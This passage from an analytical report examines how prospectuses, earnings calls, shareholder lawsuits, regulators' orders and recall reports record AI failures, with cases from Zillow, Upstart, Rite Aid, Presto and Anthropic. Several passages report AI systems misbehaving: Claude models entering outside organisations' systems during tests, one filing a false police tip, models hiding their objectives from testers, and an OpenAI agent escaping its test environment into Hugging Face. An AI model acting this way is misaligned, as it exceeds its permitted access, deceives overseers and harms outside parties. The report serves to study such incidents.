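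Rijo found that in Amendment No. 1 Anthropic added a statement that "we may imminently meet" a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for deciding what safeguards its models need. The threshold is "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI." The statement is a forecast based on internal estimates and Anthropic's expectations for future models.

The company added the new passage between 26 October and 2 November. The research probably didn't change much in a week, and the wording more likely came from a review already under way. Rijo says a first amendment usually either answers comments from SEC staff or updates the financial statements, and puts this one in the second group. Even a mainly financial amendment can therefore contain new information about safety. The SEC normally publishes its staff's comments some weeks after an offering takes effect, and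 these could show whether the staff asked for the passage.

| Fact | First public source | What the filing added |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models entered real outside systems during tests | Anthropic's own reports, 30 July to 9 September 2026 | Probably no new incident, but legal liability for the account |
| Anthropic delayed pre-training by more than a month | Apparently the S-1 | The fact, the length of the delay and the reason |
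| Claude writes much of Anthropic's code | Risk Report, August 2026, or earlier | A vaguer figure, and a warning about what misaligned models could do |
| AI is speeding up Anthropic's research | Risk Report, August 2026, or earlier | In Amendment No. 1, a forecast that it may soon reach a safety threshold |
| The government stopped using Claude | President Trump's announcement, February 2026 | A warning about lost customers |

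The earlier reports are the better source on what happened in the test incidents, and the prospectus mainly adds a reason to believe them. Anthropic could have left the reports on its website, but by repeating their substance in a registration statement, it exposed itself and its banks to lawsuits if the account is materially false. That makes the account somewhat more credible, though the prospectus is not an independent source because both versions come from Anthropic.

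### Candour and its limits

Nolan describes the risk factors as perhaps the wildest set "ever seen from a company vying to go public". It is reasonable to call them candid, because Anthropic conceded that its safeguards had failed before and that its alignment measurements might get worse, even though it had good reasons to write as little as the law allows. It told investors that its public statements about the dangers of AI "may be used against us in litigation", and that its views on safety could bring "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). The Federal Trade Commission had also subpoenaed it over possible consumer protection violations.

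When Anthropic warns investors that a product may be dangerously powerful, it also tells them that the product is powerful, so not every alarming statement is against its interest. According to the Associated Press, Anthropic also presented the share sale as a step toward mitigating the risks of AI. An admission deserves more trust when it is hard to see how it would help sell the shares. By that standard, the admissions about circumvented safeguards and less reliable measurements deserve more trust than the statement about weapons.

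Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI safety closely, concluded from the same document that Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". He objected that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and only in the passive voice, and that it treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering matter. He thought Anthropic wanted to sound like a normal company.

The sentence about existential risk supports this. "Concerns have been raised" does not commit the company to anything, while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. An investor who read only that sentence would not guess that he holds such a view. The criticism about alignment is harder to accept in full. Anthropic did tell investors about models that conceal their objectives from the people testing them, which is hardly an ordinary engineering problem. Mowshowitz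 also thinks the company understated its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, though it did disclose one such sacrifice, the training delay.

The two readings are compatible because they are mostly about different things. Those who find the filing candid are impressed by how many dangers it covers and by what it concedes, while Mowshowitz objects to how it describes future danger. For a study of AI failures in use, the concessions matter more, and their main weakness is their lack of detail.

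Chakravorti objects instead that Anthropic disclosed how AI could harm its shareholders but not how it could harm everyone else. This objection follows directly from the materiality test. The filing mentions overreliance on AI once, in passing, and never mentions deskilling, the loss of skills in people who rely on AI. Chakravorti wants the company to publish a separate "Public Risk Statement", and compares the prospectus with a register of 103 AI risks that he assembled with the charity Oxfam. Some of the examples are less convincing, at least as criticism of this filing. They include people whom a Dutch fraud-detection algorithm wrongly flagged and Kenyan workers who labelled toxic content for OpenAI. Neither case involved Claude, so readers would not expect to find them in Anthropic's prospectus.

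A better check on completeness would start with incidents that did involve Claude. Anthropic published another set on 9 October 2026, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. In one of them, a Claude model submitted a false tip to Philadelphia police about a homicide. A researcher could list every incident in the company's own reports up to the filing date, then mark whether the prospectus describes it, covers it only in general terms, or omits it. Chincholikar and Chawla used much the same method on 10-Ks, but started with incidents drawn from news reports. The advantage of using the developer's own reports is that the company must have known about any incident it left out.

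### Other developers' prospectuses

It is hard to judge how unusual Anthropic's filing is because there is little to compare it with. OpenAI had also filed by June, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, but the public cannot read its confidential draft, and people now expect its share sale in 2027.

The closest comparison is SpaceX, which owns xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot. SpaceX raised $75 billion when it went public in June 2026, according to CBS News. Grok already had well-documented failures by then. In July 2025 it posted praise of Hitler on the social network X, and in early 2026 several regulators opened investigations after users had it produce sexualised images of real people.

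But SpaceX also launches rockets and sells satellite internet, and the materiality test applies to the company as a whole. A chatbot scandal that would alarm investors in Anthropic might matter little to investors in SpaceX. If a known Grok failure were missing from SpaceX's prospectus, that would be weaker evidence of concealment than a known Claude failure missing from Anthropic's.

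## Losses, restatements and shareholder lawsuits

An AI failure that costs a company enough money affects its accounts, even if its risk factors are vague. Accounting rules require a write-down when a model led the company to overpay for something it still owns. If the model instead reduced sales, revenue is lower, but no line in the accounts shows by how much. In both cases, readers learn the cause only if executives explain it, and the most useful explanations often come in press releases and calls with analysts.

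### Zillow's price forecasts

In 2018, the US property website Zillow began buying houses to resell quickly, in a business called Zillow Offers. To decide what to pay, it had to predict what each house would sell for months later. On 2 November 2021, Zillow Group (2021) announced a write-down of about $304 million because it had bought homes in the third quarter for more than it now expected to sell them for. It expected another $240 million to $265 million of losses in the fourth quarter. It closed the business and cut about a quarter of its staff.

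Under US accounting rules, companies value goods held for sale at the lower of what they paid and what they expect to receive after selling costs. The $304 million write-down therefore depended on a new forecast of house prices. Zillow Group's inventory losses in the next quarter were smaller than it had expected, so the new forecast may also have been wrong, this time by being too low.

The Real Deal's *Zillow reports $880M loss on failed home-flipping business* (2022) says that Zillow wrote off more than half a billion dollars on its houses and lost about $25,000, before interest, on each one it sold. The write-downs measure the forecasting failure better than the $880 million total loss, which also includes other costs. In the third quarter, for example, the housing division lost $422 million before tax, $118 million more than that quarter's write-down.

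Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, said that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated". The November press release doesn't mention an algorithm or a model. Zillow also left out how far its forecasts had missed and whether its staff had followed them when making offers.

Two weeks earlier, Zillow had blamed a labour shortage for a pause in new offers, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021). That may have been true, since in November Zillow still blamed its low revenue on limited capacity to renovate and resell homes. But a researcher who recorded the cause in October would have missed the forecasts.

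### Unity's bad data

Unity makes software for building video games and sells advertising inside them. *Story Stocks* explains that Unity's Audience Pinpointer tool uses machine learning to decide how much to bid for each chance to show an advertisement. On the *U Q1 2022 Earnings Call* (2022), Unity told analysts that a platform fault had made the tool less accurate. It also said that some of the tool's training data had lost its value, partly because Unity had taken in bad data from a large customer.

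Unity put the cost at about $110 million in 2022, and expected 60% of that in the second quarter, 30% in the third and 10% in the fourth. It gave one figure for both problems and didn't name the customer. The opening of Unity's (2022) results announcement for the same quarter reported record revenue and "slower growth in Operate", the division that includes advertising, but didn't mention that a model had failed.

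The $110 million is the difference between the revenue Unity expected and the revenue it thought it would have received if nothing had gone wrong. Nobody can look up the second number, and auditors don't check estimates of this kind.

By August, Unity (2022) had fixed the data problems, but it still cut its full-year revenue forecast to between $1.3 billion and $1.35 billion. On that month's call, a transcript of which Unity filed with the SEC, a Goldman Sachs analyst asked how much bad data, the economy and competition had each contributed to the shortfall. If bad data had been the whole problem, fixing it should have ended the cuts, so the model probably explains only part of Unity's bad year.

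### Upstart's cautious model

A more recent case is Upstart, whose AI models assess loan applicants for banks and other lenders. In the third quarter of 2025, the models detected signs of a weaker economy, which led to fewer approvals and higher interest rates. The share of applications that became loans fell from 23.9% to 20.6%. According to Upstart's *UPST Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), fee revenue was about $259 million, roughly 6% below what the company had expected, which implies a shortfall of about $17 million.

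In his prepared remarks, the chief executive, Dave Girouard, said the system was "behaving exactly as it was designed". Later in the call, he told an analyst it was "maybe overreacting". Paul Gu, the chief technology officer, said the model had partly responded to changes that weren't real, because it learns about the economy from a sample of borrowers' repayments and any sample contains some random noise. Gu said Upstart had since changed its calibration methods and expected the change to halve the unwanted swings.

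The part of the tightening caused by noise was an AI failure, though a mild one compared with others. Executives told investors how much it cost Upstart but not how it affected borrowers. Upstart's platform made about 428,000 loans that quarter. By a rough calculation, it would have made nearly 70,000 more if the same share of applications had become loans as in the previous quarter. Many of those 70,000 applicants were not wrongly refused, because some of the warning signs were real, some applicants declined offers with worse terms, and Upstart's marketing had reached people who were less likely to qualify.

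Companies do not have to file transcripts of these calls, so someone who searches only EDGAR could miss Gu's explanation.

### Why restatements rarely record AI failures

None of these failures required a restatement. The US accounting standard for corrections, ASC 250, separates changes of estimate from errors. A change of estimate follows from new information, and the company applies it only to the current and future periods. An error is a mistake in arithmetic or in applying accounting rules, or an oversight or misuse of facts that existed when the company prepared the accounts. Only a material error can require a restatement.

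Suppose a company buys 100 houses in March for $400,000 each. Its model predicts that each will sell for $430,000, which would leave $410,000 after $20,000 in selling costs. That is more than the company paid, so it values the houses at their cost of $40 million in its first-quarter accounts.

In June, after prices fall, the model predicts a sale price of $390,000. After selling costs, that leaves $370,000, which is $30,000 less than the company paid. The company writes off $3 million in the second quarter. It does not restate its first-quarter accounts, because $430,000 was a reasonable forecast in March.

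Now suppose prices had already fallen by the end of March, but a software fault had fed the model last year's sales. With the right data, the model would have predicted $390,000 from the start. The company misused facts that already existed, so its first-quarter profit was $3 million too high.

| | Prices fell after March | The model used last year's sales |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the houses first published for March | $40 million | $40 million |
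| Correct value for March | $40 million | $37 million |
| Quarter that bears the $3 million loss | Second | First |
| Restatement | No | Yes, if material |

In accounting, much of what an engineer would call model error counts as a change of estimate. This includes overreactions to noise and predictions that were wrong because the world changed. Zillow had even less to correct, because it bought the homes and wrote them down in the same quarter. Unity received less money and correctly recorded the smaller amount, so its shortfall was neither an estimate nor an error in the accounts.

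The line between an error and a change of estimate isn't always clear. If a coding mistake biases a forecast slightly for a year, a company could argue for either, and it has good reasons to prefer a change of estimate. Correcting an error can require a restatement, which makes lawsuits more likely. Since 2023, stock exchange rules have also required listed companies that restate their results to recover bonuses that executives received because of the misstated figures.

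No company appears to have publicly attributed a restatement to an AI system. This is only weak evidence that AI hasn't caused one, because a company that restates its loan losses might describe "an error in the calculation of the allowance" without mentioning what kind of software did the calculation.

Not every amended filing is a restatement. Upstart's *Form 10-Q/A* (2026), an amended quarterly report from August 2026, would turn up in a search for corrected filings by AI companies, but Upstart filed it solely to fix a typing error in one sentence, which gave the fourth quarter of 2025 instead of 2024. In the corrected sentence, Upstart states that personal loans made from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2024, and again in the fourth quarter of 2024, will probably earn less than the target it set when it made them. Upstart only had to update its forecast to reflect this,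 not amend a filing. The statement is an unusually specific admission about how a model's loans have performed, although the economy may be partly to blame.

### What shareholders' lawyers add

When bad news makes a company's share price fall, investors often sue, alleging that executives hid the problem. Their lawyers have to explain what went wrong before they can demand the company's internal documents. The 1995 law that protects many company forecasts also generally halts discovery until the judge has ruled on any motion to dismiss. It requires the complaint to contain specific facts that strongly suggest an intent to deceive, or at least recklessness.

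Lawyers therefore hire investigators to interview former employees. The complaint usually identifies each witness by a label such as "CW-1" (confidential witness 1), with a job title, dates of employment and a summary of what the person saw. For example, a data scientist may remember warning a manager that a model was failing, which a company would not put in a 10-K.

The witnesses behind these accounts are not under oath, may have left on bad terms, and may have seen only one team's work. The lawyers choose what to include and write the summaries. In a case about tests on Boeing's 787 aircraft, a key confidential witness denied saying what the lawyers had attributed to him, and a court later penalised the law firm. Several witnesses from different teams who describe the same fault are much better evidence than one.

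Investors suing Zillow allege that managers wanted to buy houses faster and, in an internal push known as Project Ketchup, raised offers above what the company's pricing models recommended. If this unproven allegation is true, the $304 million write-down reflects a management decision as well as bad forecasts, and saying that Zillow's algorithm overpaid for houses is at best incomplete. Readers could not have learned of this possibility from the company's November press release.

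Shareholders first sued Upstart in 2022, after the company disclosed that it was holding about $604 million of loans itself. A notice from the law firm Bernstein Litowitz Berger & Grossmann (2022) alleges that the model couldn't assess credit risk properly as interest rates and inflation rose, and that Upstart had backed less and less creditworthy borrowers. In April 2026 another investor sued over the opposite problem, alleging that Upstart's 2025 model was too cautious. The D&O Diary's *Lending Platform Hit with AI-Related Securities Suit* (2026), a blog post by a lawyer who has followed such cases for decades, expresses some surprise at the second accusation.

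The 2026 suit shows what happens when lawyers have no inside witnesses. *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (2026) relies on Upstart's public statements, analysts' reports and other published material. It adds almost nothing to the earnings call about how the model worked, and in places it makes the executives' words sound worse than they were:

- Girouard's "maybe overreacting" became a revelation that the model had "overreact[ed]".
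- Gu said that "there's always some kind of sampling and measurement error". In the complaint, he acknowledged that the model was "plagued by" such errors.
- In the quoted passages about the bad quarter, the executives speak of "our model" or "our risk models". The lawyers attribute the problem to Model 22, the version launched that May, and insert its name in brackets into one of the quotations.

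The lawyers may well be right about Model 22, since it was Upstart's newest model and executives had credited it with the previous quarter's growth. But The D&O Diary then reported that Upstart itself had blamed Model 22. A researcher who found both documents could easily mistake the lawyers' inference for an admission by Upstart that a second source had confirmed.

Shareholders and safety researchers also look for different things in the same evidence. Gu told analysts that "we were knowingly making a choice with our model" to be more conservative on credit. The plaintiff's lawyers highlight this remark because it suggests that executives knew about a problem and kept quiet. For someone studying AI failures, it also suggests that the caution was deliberate, which makes it weaker evidence of a malfunction.

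### How the cases have gone

Neither the Zillow case nor the main Upstart case has reached trial, and after five years of litigation no court has decided why Zillow overpaid. The judge in the Zillow case let most of the claims go ahead, according to Hagens Berman (2024), the firm representing the investors. He allowed the investors to sue as a group in August 2024, and the Ninth Circuit upheld that decision in September 2025, as Law360 reported. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear Zillow's appeal on 5 October 2026, according to its docket for *Zillow Group, Inc., et al., Petitioners v. Jeremy Jaeger* (2026). The trial is due to start in September 2027, according to Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al*.

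In the investors' 2022 lawsuit against the lending platform Upstart, the judge allowed some claims about the AI model and rejected others, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lending Platform Upstart Loses Bid to Escape Investors’ AI Suit* (2023). He let the investors sue as a group in March 2025. In August 2026, Upstart reported that the case was still pending and called the remaining claims "without merit".

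In a similar case that has ended, investors accused Opendoor, another company that buys and resells homes, of misleading them about its pricing algorithm. A judge approved a $39 million settlement in January 2026, of which the lawyers received $9.75 million plus expenses, according to Bloomberg Law's *Opendoor’s $39 Million Investor Settlement Gets Final Court Nod* (2026). The case produced detailed allegations but, like most securities class actions that survive a motion to dismiss, no finding on whether they were true, so it didn't establish whether the algorithm worked as Opendoor had claimed.

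### Counting the lawsuits

Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings 2026 Midyear Assessment* (2026) counts 15 AI-related securities class actions in federal courts in the first half of 2026, compared with 16 in all of 2025, 15 in 2024 and 7 in 2023. The consulting firm says filings are on pace to nearly double the 2025 total. That pace may not hold. In 2025, 12 of the 16 cases came in the first half, according to Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings 2025 Year in Review*, so doubling the first-half count would have given 24 for the year.

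Cornerstone does not report how many of these suits concern exaggerated claims and how many concern malfunctions. It sorts them by the defendant's connection to AI:

| What the suit concerns | Filings, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Developing AI products for customers | 6 |
| Using AI to improve existing products | 2 |
| Both of these | 1 |
| Data centres | 2 |
| AI infrastructure or hardware | 1 |
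| Both of these | 3 |
| Total | 15 |

The six suits about data centres, infrastructure and hardware are unlikely to describe an AI system giving wrong results. At most about nine others might, and the true number could be much lower, because some of those nine probably concern sales, costs or products that never worked as advertised.

Shareholders have to show that someone misled them, so a suit about a malfunction is nearly always also about an exaggerated claim, and the two kinds may not separate cleanly. The 2026 complaint against Upstart is about both, because the investor alleges that the model overreacted and that executives overstated its accuracy. Counting the complaints that describe particular wrong results from a system in use would be more useful than trying to sort them. This would require reading every complaint, which is manageable at 15 every six months.

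The sums of money in these counts can also mislead, because a small error at a very large company can outweigh a serious failure at a small one. AI-related suits made up 13% of the class actions in Cornerstone's main count for the first half of 2026, but 73%, or $385 billion, of the fall in market value that it measured. Cornerstone calculates the fall from the change in each company's market value when the alleged truth came out, and warns that this change can include the effects of unrelated news.

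The Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse, a public database of securities class actions, has paused updates to its website during a restructuring. Its page on the first Upstart suit was last reviewed in June 2025. Researchers doing their own count therefore have to check court dockets or the company's filings for the current status of a case.

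## Orders and settlements from regulators

A regulator can make a company hand over internal records before deciding whether to bring a case, whereas the investor who sued Upstart in 2026 had only published material. As a result, a few regulators' orders and complaints state how many errors an AI system made, a number that no reporter or shareholder could have worked out.

### What regulators can demand, and what they publish

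The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, gathers evidence through civil investigative demands. These work like subpoenas and can require documents, written answers and sworn testimony. A company can ask the agency to narrow or cancel a demand, and the agency can ask a court to enforce it. The SEC and state attorneys general have similar powers.

In July 2020 Reuters reported that the drugstore chain Rite Aid had installed face recognition in about 200 stores. Its reporters could visit stores and interview people, but they could not count the system's mistakes. The FTC's complaint against Rite Aid (FTC, 2023) counted some of them, apparently from the system's own alert records.

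The public sees only part of what an agency collects. US law keeps most material from an FTC investigation confidential, and the agency needs to publish only enough to show a violation. For example, the FTC alleges that Rite Aid's alerts were "significantly more likely" to have low confidence scores in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group. The agency must have compared the scores to allege this, but it published none of them.

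Four cases show how much the published numbers vary:

| Company and system | Period or date | Main number | Evidential status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rite Aid, face recognition in shops | December 2019 to July 2020 | Thousands of false matches, but no error rate | FTC allegation, partly based on staff records |
| Workado, detector of AI-written text | Complaint of April 2025 | 53% accuracy in a test, 98% claimed | FTC allegation |
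| Presto, drive-through ordering | September 2022 to December 2023 | People entered 100% of orders, or about 70% with a newer version | SEC assertion that matches Presto's own filings |
| Pieces Technologies, clinical summaries | Agreement of September 2024 | Under 1 severe error in 100,000 claimed, no measured rate | Texas's assertion, which Pieces disputes |

### False matches at Rite Aid

Rite Aid's cameras compared shoppers' faces with a database of at least tens of thousands of people the company suspected of wrongdoing. When a match had a high enough confidence score, the software sent an alert to employees' phones. Most entries in the database carried the instruction "Approach and Identify", which meant asking the person to leave and calling the police if they refused. The alerts generally didn't show the confidence score.

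Most of the FTC's figures cover the eight months from December 2019 to July 2020:

- Employees recorded thousands of false matches.
- More than 5,000 alerts came from stores over 100 miles from the one that had added the person to the database.
- More than 2,000 alerts came so soon after another alert for the same person, in a distant place, that one person could not plausibly have caused both.

These figures probably overlap, so adding them up would count some alerts more than once. They also differ in strength, because employees judged the first group to be wrong, while the FTC inferred errors in the other two from where the alerts occurred. Some of those alerts may be correct, since a real shoplifter can travel 100 miles. Some of the 2,000 implausible alerts may also be correct, because the person may really have been in one of the two places.

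None of this gives an error rate, because employees recorded no outcome for about two thirds of all alerts. For example, one photograph from a store in the Bronx set off more than 1,000 alerts between mid-May and July 2020, over 99% of them in or near Los Angeles. These were nearly 5% of all alerts in the period, which implies a total of somewhat more than 20,000. Employees recorded an outcome for fewer than 3% of the photograph's alerts, always "Bad Match", so Rite Aid could have known little about the rest. The missing error rate is part of the FTC's case, which alleges that Rite Aid never tested the system's accuracy before or after installing it.

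The complaint also says that employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match, and that they called the police on a Black woman whom the system had matched to a picture of what employees called "a white lady with blonde hair". Rite Aid had investigated the second incident internally, which makes it better evidence than an agency's general statement about harm.

Rite Aid settled, and said in a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *FTC bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition surveillance for five years* that the allegations concerned a pilot in a limited number of stores, which it had ended before the FTC's investigation began. Neither point contradicts the counts. The settlement bans the company from using face recognition for five years and requires it to delete the images and the algorithms built from them, according to EPIC's *FTC Targets Rite Aid’s Discriminatory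 Use of Facial Recognition, Imposes 5-Year Moratorium*. Deletion protects the people in the database, but it probably also prevents anyone from rerunning the matches to work out how often the system was wrong.

### AI washing

The FTC's case against Rite Aid is mainly about harm from operating an AI system. Under the FTC Act, a practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. The Act also bans deceptive claims, and the agency does not have to show that a product hurt anyone to prove deception.

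AI washing cases are about deception, and some involve no AI failure. For example, a fund that falsely claims to pick shares with AI has no AI system that could fail. These cases are useful to safety researchers mainly when the regulator measured what the system did to show that a claim was false.

Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and claimed it was over 98% accurate across all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT (Federal Register, 2025). The FTC alleged in April 2025 that independent testing had found the tool 53% accurate on general-purpose content.

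The complaint also suggests why the model failed. It was trained on abstracts of scholarly articles, while Workado's customers typically submitted marketing copy and other plain prose, according to Truth in Advertising's *2025 Deceptive Ad Trends*. Workado had not trained the model itself or tested it on the kind of text its customers submitted. Machine learning researchers use the term "distribution shift" for this mismatch between a model's training data and the material it is used on.

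The meaning of the 53% is less clear, because two sources describe it differently. The FTC's announcement presents it as accuracy, which normally means the share of all texts that a tool sorts correctly. Truth in Advertising describes it as the share of AI-written texts that the tool identified. Suppose a test uses 100 texts by AI and 100 by people. With an overall accuracy of 53%, the tool sorts 106 of the 200 correctly, barely better than guessing. If it identifies 53 of the AI texts and mislabels none of the human texts, it sorts 153 correctly, or 76.5%. Recording the number accurately therefore requires knowing how the test defined it.

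According to the FTC, the final order bars Workado from advertising the detector's accuracy unless it has competent and reliable evidence. The case concerned Workado's claims, and the order does not require the company to improve the detector.

#### Presto's human order takers

Presto sold Presto Voice as a way to automate drive-through ordering. In five registration statements between October 2022 and May 2023, it told investors that the product eliminated human order taking. It also claimed that over 95% of orders needed no "intervention".

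According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), the version built on Presto's own technology turned the customer's speech into text. Workers in countries such as the Philippines and India then read the text and entered every order, because the software could not process any without them. A newer version, which Presto began testing in restaurants in June 2023, could finish some orders alone, but people still entered about 70% of orders.

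Presto's 95% figure for orders needing no intervention counted only interventions by restaurant staff, so it could include orders entered by a worker in the Philippines. Even by this measure, Presto's own technology averaged 85% in December 2023. In January 2023, one executive had complained that the company was quoting its figure to investors without disclosing that "AI is doing NONE of the work".

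Presto settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The 70% and 100% figures are stronger evidence than that suggests, because Presto itself admitted both in its filings in late 2023, after learning of the investigation. The SEC probably got the figures from Presto, though, so its findings and Presto's filings are not independent measurements.

Gizmodo's *The Secret Behind AI Drive-Thrus* used Presto's November filing to report that people helped with 70% of orders. In an 8-K on 14 December, Presto said that the 70% applied only to the few restaurants testing the newest version. At most of the others, people were involved in every order. An incident database that relied on the 70% figure would make the system look more capable than it was.

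The order shows that the software could not do the job alone, but not how often the software misheard customers. The workers may have corrected most of its mistakes before customers got the wrong food. The figures also don't cover every Presto Voice unit. Presto's largest customer used units with technology from another company, which the SEC calls "Supplier A" in most of the order but names as Hi Auto in a footnote. The SEC doesn't say how often people stepped in for those units.

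The SEC ordered Presto to stop violating the law but imposed no civil penalty, as The D&O Diary notes. The SEC considered the company's cooperation and poor finances, so the lack of a fine does not show that the problem was minor. The order does not establish deliberate deception, because negligence is enough to violate the anti-fraud provision the SEC used.

#### An error rate that Texas doubted

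Pieces Technologies sells hospitals an AI system that summarises patients' condition and treatment for staff. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000, where a hallucination is a false statement that an AI system presents as fact.

The Texas attorney general reached an agreement with Pieces in September 2024. In it, the state calls the claimed rate "likely inaccurate" and alleges that Pieces "may have violated" its consumer protection law, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. The attorney general's announcement was much less cautious, stating that the investigation had found deceptive claims that put the public interest at risk. Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing", stands by its rate and considers the announcement a misrepresentation. The agreement is the better guide to what the state established,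 because both sides signed it.

Texas did not publish a corrected rate, so the case is evidence that Pieces may have overstated its accuracy, but it doesn't show how often its product made errors. The advertised rate of 1 in 100,000 would also have been hard to prove. If a company checks a random sample of summaries and finds no severe errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 divided by the sample size, at 95% confidence. Ten thousand summaries with no severe errors would therefore support only a rate below about 3 in 10,000, which is 30 times the advertised rate. Pieces would have needed about 300,000 such summaries to support the rate it advertised.

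Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries. If the error rates are per summary, the advertised rate would mean at most about 54 severe errors, while a rate of 3 in 10,000 would mean about 1,600.

Pieces agreed either to explain its metrics clearly or to have an outside auditor substantiate them. Texas law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024), but Pieces paid none.

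Other deception cases contain no error rate. The FTC's 2025 order against DoNotPay, which advertised its chatbot as a "robot lawyer", settled allegations that the company had never tested whether the chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. The allegations are a reason to distrust the product, but they do not show how often the chatbot was wrong.

### Open inquiries into Anthropic and OpenAI

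The FTC began investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies in the summer of 2026 and confirmed the investigation on 30 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026). On 14 October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands of more than 50 pages each, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The demands cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies.

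On 26 October, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, the latest step it has confirmed in its investigation. A spokesperson told Curi that people at other AI companies had also received such demands (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). The investigation has not yet produced a public complaint or order.

The European Commission is asking about two sets of incidents from the same summer. In one, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In the other, Anthropic's Claude got into outside organisations' systems during tests. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the Commission's AI Office. The office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human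 direction’*.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission could open formal proceedings that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported on 6 December that the Commission had told Bloomberg it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. A dataset that recorded a formal EU investigation from October would therefore be wrong, despite that month's headlines that the EU "investigates" OpenAI and Anthropic.

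An open inquiry shows what a regulator wants to know, but not that a company broke the law. When the FTC confirmed its investigation, it had not publicly identified the conduct it was examining. The inquiries also do not independently confirm the incidents, because OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed them first. Ranking companies by the number of inquiries might penalise those that disclosed the most, since regulators would have less reason to question a company that kept a similar incident quiet.

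The inquiries could still produce valuable evidence, because the FTC can demand internal messages and test logs that the companies chose not to publish. Some of that material might appear in a later complaint, but an agency can close an investigation without publishing what it learned.

### Which failures produce an order

A regulator can act only on failures its legal powers cover, and those powers also affect what it records. In April 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, which makes the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million. When the authority first blocked Replika in 2023, it cited tests in which the chatbot gave replies unsuitable for children. But it fined Luka for using personal data without a proper legal basis, giving an inadequate privacy notice and lacking age checks. The fine is good evidence that Luka failed to keep children out, but weak evidence of how often the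 chatbot gave them harmful replies.

The Commission faces a similar limit. The EU's AI Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that this puts the summer's test incidents beyond the Commission's reach. But people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. Vehicle regulators, by contrast, can order recalls of defective cars whether or not the maker deceived anyone.

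Limited budgets further narrow which cases regulators bring. The FTC polices most of the US economy with fewer than 1,500 employees, so it has reason to prefer cases it can prove cheaply. Workado, for example, had published a precise accuracy figure that a test could contradict. Rite Aid was already under a 2010 FTC order on data security, which required it to keep certain documents and let the agency inspect them. A company that makes no specific claims and keeps few records may cause just as much harm and be much harder to pursue.

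Politics matters too. The SEC issued its order against Presto on 14 January 2025, six days before a new president took office. The title of Ropes & Gray's *AI Washing Enforcement in the Final Days of the Gensler Administration* (2025) refers to this timing. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the FTC's 2026 investigation became public one day after technology leaders signed a self-regulation accord at the White House. Curi thinks the government's focus on Anthropic appears to confirm the company's warning about disproportionate scrutiny. That is possible, given Anthropic's legal dispute with the government, but OpenAI also received a demand for documents.

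The clearest example is Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool. In September 2024 the FTC alleged that the tool could generate consumer reviews regardless of whether they were accurate, and that some users had generated hundreds or thousands of them. In December the agency banned Rytr from offering a review-writing service. Commissioners Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak dissented.

A year later, with Ferguson as chairman, the FTC withdrew the Rytr order. Under President Trump's AI Action Plan, the agency had to review past orders that might burden AI innovation, and this was the first one it withdrew as a result, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*. The five-seat commission had only two members at the time, both Republicans (Broadband Breakfast, *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr*, 2025).

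In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the two commissioners argued that the original complaint did not describe a violation. It never alleged that anyone had published a false review written with Rytr, and it acknowledged that the tool had legitimate uses. This objection is serious, but it would have been equally serious in 2024. The commissioners cited no new evidence about the tool, but the commission's membership had changed, and so had what the White House wanted from it.

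They also did not dispute that some users had generated thousands of reviews. A researcher can therefore keep that detail as an unproved allegation, mark the order as withdrawn and not count it as a violation. The case rested on what users might do with the reviews, not on a measured AI failure.

The FTC under Ferguson still brought the case against Workado, and in the Rytr decision it promised to keep pursuing companies that deceive consumers about what their AI can do. Its orders from this period may therefore overrepresent false claims about AI relative to harm from its use. State regulators address some of that harm. In July 2025, the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle the Massachusetts attorney general's allegations that its AI lending model put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage.

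## Recalls and investigations of self-driving systems

A manufacturer that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must report it to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), even if the defect costs the company little. NHTSA publishes these reports, and those on driverless cars are among the most detailed accounts companies write of their own AI failures.

### What a recall report contains

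The company must state how many vehicles the recall covers, what share of them have the defect, what goes wrong, what harm could follow, how it learned of the problem and what the remedy is.

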